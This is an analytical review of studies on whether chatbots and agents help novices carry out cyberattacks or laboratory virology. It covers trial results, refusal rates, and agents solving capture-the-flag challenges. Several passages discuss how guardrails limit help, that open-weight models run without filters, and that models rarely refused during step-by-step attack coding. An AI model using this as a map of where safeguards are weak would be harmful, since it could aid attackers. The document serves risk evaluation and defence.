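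Onboarding uplift could matter a good deal even if it seldom helps a particular beginner complete an attack, because it may keep people trying for longer than a one-off trial can follow. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to patch known vulnerabilities and prepare for more persistent attackers. They advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to build advanced cyber capabilities.

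### What refusals do to the estimate

The models refused at least one query from half of the about 78 participants in the AI half of the trial (around 39 people), and 40% of those people (around 16) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that this made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured how access to commercial chatbots as sold, with their guardrails in place, affected novices. The result probably understates what novices could get from the underlying models if the models never refused.

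We can roughly estimate how much too low the 18-point average gain is. Suppose that novices met refusals as often as everyone else, and that refusals cancelled the whole benefit of AI for the fifth of users who needed three or more follow-ups. The other four-fifths must then have gained an average of 22.5 points. If refusals instead cancelled the benefit for the half of users who met at least one, the other half must have gained an average of 36 points. The lower figure is more plausible, because a refusal that only slows people down matters less than one that denies them help, especially when they have eight hours to spend. Both figures are at least as uncertain as the original 18 points.

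To measure the effect of refusals, researchers would have to give some participants, chosen at random, a version of the model without guardrails. Simply comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be unreliable. Someone who never gets beyond the basics may never ask for an exploit, so the people whom the chatbot refused could be those who had got furthest. Such a comparison might even suggest that refusals help participants. In a separate test of phishing, Meta used versions of Llama 3 that did not refuse requests, to separate the effect of safety training from the model's ability.

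Refusals may also have reduced chatbots' help more at the end of a chain than at the start, if chatbots explained concepts freely but refused to help with exploits. Some of the apparent limit on execution uplift would then come from the guardrails. But refusals are unlikely to be the main reason people failed the harder chains, since half of the AI users never encountered one and nearly everyone failed.

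Real attackers might find refusals easier or harder to deal with than the participants did. They have more time to reword a request or switch to another model, but they cannot truthfully say they are taking part in an authorised exercise. How much trouble refusals cause also varies by field and by study. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied novices doing biology tasks, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards.

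Guardrails can also change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues note that updates to models and safety filters can alter what participants receive, so people who take part in January may not get the same help as people who take part in September. An average over several months and several models could combine quite different levels of assistance.

The refusals in the trial came from closed models, which their developers run and can monitor. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. In July 2026, AISI reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. With either gap, open-weight models would have matched the trial's August 2025 chatbots by the middle of 2026. A novice who can set one up can now get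 advice of similar quality with fewer refusals, so the trial's estimate is more likely to be too low than too high for that person.

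## Studies of how novices and experts work with AI on hacking exercises

Nearly everyone in RAND's trial failed the harder attack chains, but the completion rate doesn't show whether a novice never found the flaw or found it, ran an exploit and gave up when it crashed. These two kinds of novice need different help, and researchers can tell them apart by recording what they type and where they spend their time. Most studies that do this are smaller and less well controlled than RAND's trial.

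### Reading an unfamiliar program

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, and attackers do it to find flaws. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues observed 24 novices and 24 experts for more than 109 hours. Each person studied two programs written for the experiment, a server and an encrypted file manager, and had AI features for only one of them, chosen at random. Participants classified themselves as novices or experts. The novices had two years' experience of reverse engineering on average, so they were junior practitioners rather than beginners.

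Participants could not run the programs. They read them in a standard tool that turns machine code back into something like source code, then explained in writing how an intruder could obtain a secret file. The researchers marked each explanation out of eight and divided the mark by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it. Basque and colleagues report a gain of 98.55% (p = 0.03), presumably calculated from unrounded figures.

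They report a medium effect size of 0.38, which matches their scale for Cliff's delta. That statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen result with AI beats one without it, minus the chance of the reverse. If there were no ties, 0.38 would mean the AI-assisted result was better about 69% of the time.

Experts gained little from AI, and novices with AI no longer differed significantly from experts. With only 24 people in each group, this does not establish that the two were equal. Novices using AI also varied widely, producing five of the ten best AI-assisted performances and nine of the ten worst. The study measured understanding per minute and did not require participants to carry out the attack, so its results are better evidence about the knowledge steps of an attack than about execution.

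The AI was most useful for recognising things many people had written about. It correctly named 85% of the functions that implement well-known algorithms, compared with 66% for humans. On the other functions, it named 57% correctly and humans 65%, but the difference was not significant. Experts with AI spent much less time on four standard functions and much more on two custom ones, which may be why they gained so little overall.

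The AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, which is what an attacker most wants from it. Participants who used the "find vulnerability" feature more tended to get lower marks (correlation −0.35, p = 0.01). Three participants reported a buffer overflow, a common type of memory error, that the AI had suggested but that did not exist. They spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned.

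The correlation is weak evidence of harm, because only 34 of the 1,517 requests used this feature and people who were already lost may have been more likely to try it. The invented flaws are better evidence, because the researchers could trace them to particular answers. But misunderstandings were equally common with and without AI, appearing in 10 of 48 write-ups in each case, so the AI seems to have introduced a new kind of mistake without making mistakes more frequent.

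The software's prewritten prompts probably helped the novices a good deal, since they did not have to decide what to ask or which details to include. Only 75 of the 1,517 requests were free conversation. For the rest, the participant clicked on a function and chose a feature, and the software sent the code to the model with a prompt the researchers had written. These prompts may also explain why people with more experience using AI for reverse engineering did no better than the others.

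### What people typed during a live contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a 24-hour campus contest in which contestants had to write their own prompts. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges and gave 41 volunteers an assistant running Claude models. Seventeen of the volunteers had never entered a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of the 41 volunteers.

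People with more AI expertise used recognised prompting techniques 66% of the time, compared with 23% for people with less expertise. They also succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27%. People with less expertise met more errors from the AI (42% against 17%) and accounted for 91% of the cases in which guardrails hindered the user, including one in which the user had asked for a target's social security number.

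The study measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI, so these comparisons cannot separate skill at prompting from experience with security challenges. Still, the logs show that the stronger contestants gave the assistant error messages, selected output and their own hypotheses. One high-scoring team told the assistant that a server appeared to be delaying its replies on purpose, which pointed the assistant towards a plausible line of attack.

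Almost no contestants, including experienced ones, checked the assistant's suggestions before acting on them. Most contestants had said beforehand that they preferred to understand code before running it, but the median time between a suggested command and the contestant's message reporting its output was 23 seconds. Contestants rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after review. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought users were often just passing messages between the AI and the computer.

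On easy challenges this could work. On harder ones, people with little security knowledge tended to leave out important context at the start and then spend a long time refining an approach that could never succeed. When they ran out of ideas, some asked for the flag or pasted in the whole challenge again in the hope of a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". In the lowest-scoring teams, 23% of requests to solve an entire challenge led to another such request for the same challenge. People usually asked again in the same conversation, where the earlier failed answers could influence the next one.

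It is unclear how well answer shopping worked. The main text reports a 13% success rate, about half the novices' overall rate, but the appendix defines the same figure as a failure rate.

Some beginners did much better. A contestant identified as User 21, who had no experience in any area of the contest, kept asking for information and used what they learned in their next request. They finished with the second-highest score among the 12 people who rated their security knowledge at zero. User 21 said the assistant had helped them solve several challenges they could not have solved otherwise, and that their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask. There was no comparison group, so we have only the contestant's word that they needed the assistant to solve those challenges. However, the logs do show a beginner using a chatbot to get through practical work, which is some evidence that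 advice can also teach execution.

### What it takes to use advice

The contest logs show the same difficulties as the failed script example. To use advice, a person has to describe the failure, judge the answer, and notice when following it has stopped helping.

Weaknesses in these skills multiply. Suppose a chatbot's answer is right 60% of the time when it receives the full error message and settings, but 20% of the time when the user says only that the script didn't work. Suppose also that a wrong answer costs five minutes if the user recognises it quickly and an hour if they don't. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each answer as independent. The average time lost to wrong answers at each failure is then:

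| | Recognises wrong answers quickly | Follows wrong answers for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the failure well | 3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Describes the failure badly | 20 minutes | 4 hours |

Two such failures would use up the eight hours that RAND's participants had. A user who learned either skill would save most of that time, which may be why asking questions helped User 21 so much.

Some wrong answers are also much harder to notice than others. A novice can see that a script has crashed, but if the AI invents a vulnerability, nothing visibly breaks, and each failed attempt to exploit it looks like a reason to try again.

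Few people seem to do this checking, judging by logs from another contest. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, analysed 48 conversations from the 2025 round of a student competition. They classed 29 as dependent on the AI, meaning the model led both the search for the flaw and the planning. Those conversations averaged fewer than two rounds, compared with about ten when the person and the AI reasoned together. Contestants repeated attempts blindly in 26 of the 48 conversations and checked results in 19. A language model assigned the labels, and human reviewers agreed with it on 12 of the 15 conversations they inspected. The sample excludes teams that solved nothing.

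*Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026) offers a similar hint from defensive work. It examined students using ChatGPT to fix security flaws and suggests that how they used it may matter more than their prior expertise, though it does not claim a causal link.

### The same model without the person

If people's prompts and lack of checking were limiting the AI's performance, an agent built on the same model should do better on its own. The campus researchers tested this by running four agents on the contest's challenges, using the same Claude models that contestants could use. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100.

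So the model could do much more than most contestants got it to do. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because they had up to three attempts at each challenge and the best one came from a team that had already done well in an AI-only contest. Removing the person was not enough to ensure good results, since the weakest agent system solved only three challenges with the same model. The better systems let the model install and operate ordinary tools directly, while the weaker ones restricted it to a fixed set of commands.

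Agents also got stuck in much the same way as novices. In one challenge, the best agent tried to run a program with a graphical window on a machine without a display, and spent the rest of its budget trying to make the program start. When the developers went back to the challenge, a person with reverse-engineering experience told the agent to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested a wider search, and the agent then solved it. With this kind of help on two challenges, its score rose to 5,700, which would have won the contest. A novice watching the same agent fail might not have known that it should stop trying to run the program.

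Xi and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. Out of 16 challenges, teams that worked with AI through conversation solved 2.7 on average, teams that used autonomous agents solved 5.5, and teams that combined the two solved 7.7. But there were 17 teams in the first group, two in the second and three in the third, and people who can build an agent probably know more to begin with.

Contest organisers can easily underestimate what AI agents can do. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers asked the organisers of a beginners' contest about their AI policy, the organisers said they did not need one because language models were not much help. An agent that the researchers built afterwards solved 20 of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes.

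### One student with an agent

An agent's user still has to set it up and deal with whatever it can't do. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate for almost a year as she did this. She had never hacked anything but had about six years of vocational experience operating and engineering computer systems. Using an open-source agent framework called Cybersecurity AI, she practised on beginners' challenges from one competition and then attempted five challenges from Austria's national contest. The researchers compared her with people who had tried the same challenges and answered a survey.

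| Challenge | Student's hours | Survey average (hours) | Student's attempts | Survey average (attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (exploiting a program) | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
| Cyber-Gateway (web) | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia (decoding a message) | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream (cryptography) | 10, unsolved | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (reverse engineering) | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

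She solved four of the five. She made more attempts than the survey average on every challenge but spent less time on each, so the agent seems to have made attempts quicker without making each one more likely to work. In the simple model's terms, it raised *r*, the number of attempts, more clearly than *s*, the chance that any one succeeds.

CorpoFeed took her so long partly because the agent could not use a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. She had to calculate a position in memory by hand. Someone with six years of systems work could do that, but many novices could not, and their attack would have ended there.

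This single case shows that a student new to hacking but not to computers can complete several challenges with an agent. It also reveals an obstacle, the debugger, that an average would hide. We cannot infer from it how many people would manage the same or whether this student would have succeeded without AI. The survey is a poor substitute for a control group, since only four to 18 people answered about each challenge and many respondents used AI themselves. The student was also one of the paper's two authors and kept her own records. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge that her technical background may explain how quickly she adapted.

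### Who gained at NeuroGrid

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest of November 2025 was far larger, with more than 1,000 active teams. It set 36 challenges over three days, and the teams with AI used agents under human supervision. Press accounts disagree about what the results meant for weaker teams. Help Net Security reported that the AI teams' advantage in challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, emphasised that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower, a figure also given in a Hack The Box press release.

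The accounts differ mainly because one is about how many challenges teams solved and the other is about how fast they solved them. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives these results:

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI ÷ solve rate without | Speed advantage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | not given |
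| Top 10% | 2.3 | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 312% |

Weaker teams had the largest relative advantage in challenges solved, while the strongest teams had the largest advantage in speed. The benchmark report does not contain the 12.5% figure or any separate result for low-ranked teams, because each row of the table includes the rows below it. Even if the figure is right, it is wrong to say that AI "hinders" a team that takes longer but solves challenges it would otherwise have failed.

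Much of the difference arose because teams with AI were about 1.6 times as likely to solve at least one challenge. Among teams that did, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges and those without solved 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 2.7 for all active teams. Hack The Box reports 3.2 because it calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages them.

None of this establishes that AI helps inexperienced people most. The contest ranked teams by their results, so a beginner with an excellent agent would count as a strong team. Top teams also have less room to improve, which limits their ratios. If the best human teams solved 60% of the challenges, for example, a perfect score with AI would be only 1.67 times as high.

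Teams also chose which group to join. Setting up an agent takes some commitment, whereas a human-only team counted as active after a single attempt. Strong teams may also be more likely to use agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had agents at a later Hack The Box event, in 2026. If the same was true at NeuroGrid, part of the apparent benefit of AI came from the skill of the teams that used it.

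Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, recommends that employers buy more training for junior staff. It argues that AI gives these workers a "productivity illusion", in which they solve more challenges without becoming more skilled. The contest logs described above give some reason to think this is true, but NeuroGrid counted solved challenges and did not test what anyone had learned.

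## The same question in biology, from written tasks to the laboratory

Researchers have asked the same question about biology, where the worry is that a chatbot could help an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen. Biology is the closest parallel to hacking because written instructions are plentiful in both fields, and beginners who follow them still fail. The usual explanation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

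Some tacit knowledge is much easier to acquire than the rest. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 article for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. These estimates rest on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists. If they are roughly right, inexperience is a weaker barrier to simple work than it sounds, but a strong barrier to fixing unfamiliar failures, which is the problem facing the novice hacker with the failed script.

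### Tasks at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that can be done entirely at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, mostly one each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were from about the same generation as those in RAND's cyber trial.

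Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They label the interval as an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The gain is large, but novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the work wrong.

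Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On one of these, a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. On the fourth set, a test of molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time.

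The models usually scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices using it. In the campus hacking contest, an agent likewise outscored most of the contestants who had access to the same models. The biology novices were less careless than those contestants, since 83.1% of them made some attempt to verify what the AI told them. But checking takes knowledge as well as effort, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

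AI gave novices no advantage on one set of tasks, where they scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given both groups the research paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hard part of finding the right source. If so, much of AI's benefit on other tasks came from helping novices find existing information quickly. The result is not a clean test of that idea, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

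Two other results support the view that a chatbot can coach someone through a problem. Scores in the AI group improved over time on most of the task sets, while scores in the internet group hardly changed. The largest gap was on a coding task about designing DNA fragments, where novices scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without. Of the study's tasks, the coding tasks are the most like hacking, because the novice can run the code and see whether it works.

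The headline figure comes from only ten people, who answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, so the study is better evidence of how AI performs across many questions than of how novices differ from one another.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to practical work by putting 153 novices in a laboratory from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both AI and the internet and 76 to have the internet alone. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, compared with eight hours in RAND's trial.

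Participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous. They told participants the goal of each task, but participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment without help from staff. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the result than in the cyber trial.

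The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The P value was 0.759, which is above 0.5 because the researchers tested only whether AI helped, and the group with AI did slightly worse. The 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better.

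Results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI. Except for cell culture and the core tasks, the percentages in the table are calculated from the differences and ratios Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (molecular cloning) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.752 |
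| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit from AI. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four without AI. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But leaving out people who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable, even though they were randomly assigned, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

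The core result also shows why multiplying average success rates can mislead. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, about 1.7 people in the internet group and 2.2 in the AI group would have finished, but five and four did. A few capable people succeeded at several tasks, and with so few finishers, the group assignment of one or two such people could reverse the comparison.

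Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual completion rates were lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence about any smaller effect.

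### Counting the steps in between

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked for partial progress. They first pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is compatible with no benefit, but it makes a very large average benefit unlikely.

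They then divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded the furthest step each person reached. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far. The exception was the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a person who reaches the fifth step also counts as having completed the previous four, so an early lead tends to persist in later steps.

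A further model estimated how AI changed each person's odds of getting past each step. For each of the four tasks, it gave a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI did not substantially increase completion but did bring a modest benefit, partly by helping people start. That conclusion is fair, but the model cannot show which steps AI helped with, because it assumes that AI has the same effect on the odds at every step. It would produce a single positive figure whether the chatbot helped people start, finish or both.

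How participants used the AI suggests some reasons for its limited benefit. They averaged about 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph. A picture of a failing culture may give a model far more information than a novice's description. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Someone who has never handled cells may learn more from watching another person do it than from reading a correct account. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

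### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

One possible explanation for all of this is tacit knowledge, meaning that the chatbot explained the work correctly but the novices lacked the manual skill to do it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, checked that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio, November 2026) by reading the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the cloning task, the only one in which the AI group did worse.

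The first step in cloning required no manual skill. Participants had to work out from the genetic sequences which of the supplied pieces of DNA fitted together. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench work.

According to the notebooks, many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method. The other 29 attempted something that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. In the conversations, the models had often given incorrect advice.

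The 41% may overestimate how everyone else would have done, since people who identify the right pieces may also be more careful at the bench. It therefore gives a rough upper limit for what better advice could have achieved at that point. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Success in the AI group would have been about 32%, well above the internet group's 18.4%, but more than half of the people with a workable plan would still have failed.

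A failure during practical work can look like a lack of skill when its cause is bad information from several days earlier. Hong and colleagues' cell culture result also counts against treating tacit knowledge as one solid barrier. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, which the researchers had not expected.

### Why AISI's findings look more positive

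AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives stronger results for novices using AI. Non-experts who used AI to write a procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also says that, in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed.

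The first finding is about written procedures, which the novices did not have to carry out. AISI scores procedures out of ten and treats anything below five as infeasible because an essential component is missing. Its staff checked a selection of the AI-written procedures in a laboratory. The effect is close in size to the one Zhang and colleagues found for computer tasks. It is also an odds ratio, so its practical meaning depends on how well people did without AI. For example, if 10% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 34% of the AI group had.

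AISI's laboratory finding measures practical work, but it does not contradict Hong and colleagues' trial, because AISI reports neither how many novices took part nor how many would have succeeded without a model. In the trial, 53 novices with AI succeeded at cell culture, but 42 people succeeded without it, so the 53 successes cannot all be credited to the chatbot.

The amount of help participants received may also explain some of the difference. Hong and colleagues gave participants no instructions or human help and left them to identify their own materials. A novice who starts with a sound procedure and needs help only when something goes wrong has an easier task, and a chatbot may be better suited to it. AISI found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on written troubleshooting questions. But AISI does not describe the conditions of its laboratory studies in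 enough detail to show how much its novices had to work out for themselves.

The two sources also differ on whether heavy users do better. AISI found that they did, while Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of AI use and success at cell culture, though their wide interval included both no link and a fairly strong one. Neither finding shows that using a model more causes success, because determined people may ask more questions, and so may people who are stuck.

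### Newer models

The laboratory trial was becoming outdated before it ended. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the trial's authors, who counted four major model releases while it was running. He proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but he considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

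Recruiting enough novices seems feasible, but putting hundreds of teams in a laboratory for eight weeks would be harder. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a recruitment drive that drew more than 2,000 registrations and yielded 527 usable teams of vetted non-specialists. The study compared an unreleased model with the internet on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

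The evidence on 2026 models in the laboratory is mostly indirect. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that newer models avoid several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and cope better with poorly written questions. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who write most of the poor questions. In November 2026, they still described greater uplift in the laboratory as something that future studies could find. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from the same month, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. A model that does well on it could give novices better advice on interpreting their results, which is where they get stuck. But the test doesn't include novices, and Zhang and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that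 people can make full use of a model's abilities.

Even a much larger effect on laboratory tasks would not raise the danger proportionally. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain in skill.

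### How far the comparison with hacking goes

The main results in security and biology are very similar. Novices with AI did much better on written work, got started more easily and made somewhat more progress, but nearly all of them failed to complete the hardest sequences. In both fields, people also got less out of the models than the models could provide. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, concludes that in biology, uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The results suggest that in both fields, gains on written questions overstate gains in completed work.

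It is less certain that a lack of practical skill explains the failures in both fields. The trials used models of the same generation, and some of the laboratory failures came from bad advice. If wrong answers also caused many of the failures in hacking, better models would raise completion rates in both fields even if novices' practical skills did not improve.

Feedback is much faster in hacking than in laboratory work. A script fails within seconds and often produces an error message that the user can paste into a chatbot. A failed cell culture may take days to notice, and the cause is not clear from the cloudy dish. In the laboratory trial, the median time to success at cell culture was 31 days with AI and 45 without. The undergraduate who practised hacking with an agent made 20 attempts at one challenge in ten hours. A chatbot that is often wrong is therefore more useful to a hacker,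 who can quickly discard bad suggestions and try again. The exception is avoiding detection, where the hacker may not notice a mistake.

Failure is also less of a setback in hacking than in biology, at least in an exercise. A failed command wastes a few minutes, while a failed experiment uses up materials and may mean starting again with new cells. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and paid participants for their time, so the participants did not bear most of these losses. Someone working alone would bear them and might give up sooner. Outside an exercise, a failed hacking attempt can alert the defenders, but the hacker can often move on to another target.

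Ready-made help replaces more of the work in hacking than in biology. Laboratory suppliers sell kits and sequencing services, and participants in the trial used both, but they still had to do the physical handling themselves. A novice hacker can copy a working exploit, so they can do more from the start than a novice biologist, and a chatbot has less to add.

The comparison is limited most by whether software can carry out the step itself. In biology, it can do the part of the work that happens on a computer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that do some biological design work on their own, while people still do most of the physical experiments. Laboratory automation is beginning to change that. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a project in which GPT-5 used an automated laboratory to improve a method of producing proteins.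 But a novice with a laptop does not have such a laboratory, which requires expensive, specialised equipment.

In the cloning task, a better model could have corrected the participants' choice of DNA, but they would still have had to do the bench work, and more than half of those with a sound plan failed at it. Almost every technical step of a cyberattack happens on a computer, so an agent that corrects the plan can also carry it out without a robot. The laboratory trial is therefore useful for judging what happens when novices must act on a chatbot's advice themselves, but it is a poor guide to what happens when an agent can act for them.

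## Tests in which the AI carries out the attack

An agent takes over the practical work. It runs a command, reads the output and uses that to choose the next command, repeating this until it reports success, the budget runs out or the user stops it.

When a novice's script runs but does nothing useful, the target may not have the flaw, the script may not fit the target, or the novice's own setup may be broken. An agent can check for all three. It can send the server an ordinary request, and if nothing comes back, the fault is probably in its own setup. If the server answers, the agent can look for a version number and compare it with the published description of the flaw. If the version is vulnerable, the agent can find the part of the script that doesn't match this server, change it and run it again, using any different error message to rule something out.

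A chatbot could suggest all of these checks, but with an agent the user doesn't have to notice the version number, copy out the error or decide what to mention. In the simple model, the agent raises *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because each attempt uses the full output of the last one. It also raises *r*, the number of attempts, because another try may take only seconds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 40 independent attempts would succeed 98.5% of the time.

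Repeated attempts are independent only if the agent changes its approach, which agents have often failed to do. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, agents solved nine of ten challenges, some for less than a dollar each. But according to SC Media, the same study found that agents tended to repeat a method after it had failed, while people were better at switching to another. AISI describes a similar weakness in earlier models, which lost track of what they had done and recovered poorly from failures, so a larger budget seldom led to more success.

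*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. This matters for novices because using more computing takes money but no skill.

### When a person has to run the code

Che and colleagues studied a case between advice and an agent, in which the model writes the code and a person runs it. Their benchmark contains eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically try, covering five of the tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They divided each task into steps and tested 10 models from four families. Most models produced functionally complete code, and the code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was the closest to ready for use. The models rarely refused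 during step-by-step work, even when they identified the safety concern in a separate test.

In an experiment alongside the benchmark, 38 human novices made 101 attempts, either with AI-written code or with only the internet. Participants got 0.88 of a step further on average with the code (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). People with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code had made no difference and each task had been equally likely to favor either condition, people with the code would have done better in at least seven tasks about 3.5% of the time.

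Another analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It gave a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, with an interval from 46% to 72%. The data are compatible with no benefit, since the interval includes 50%. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few.

Among people who did tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers when they used AI. Part of that may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, some of the low scorers had been unlucky and would have improved on another task even without AI.

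Even so, the models' mostly complete code moved novices forward by less than one step. We would expect this if much of the difficulty were in running the code and dealing with the results.

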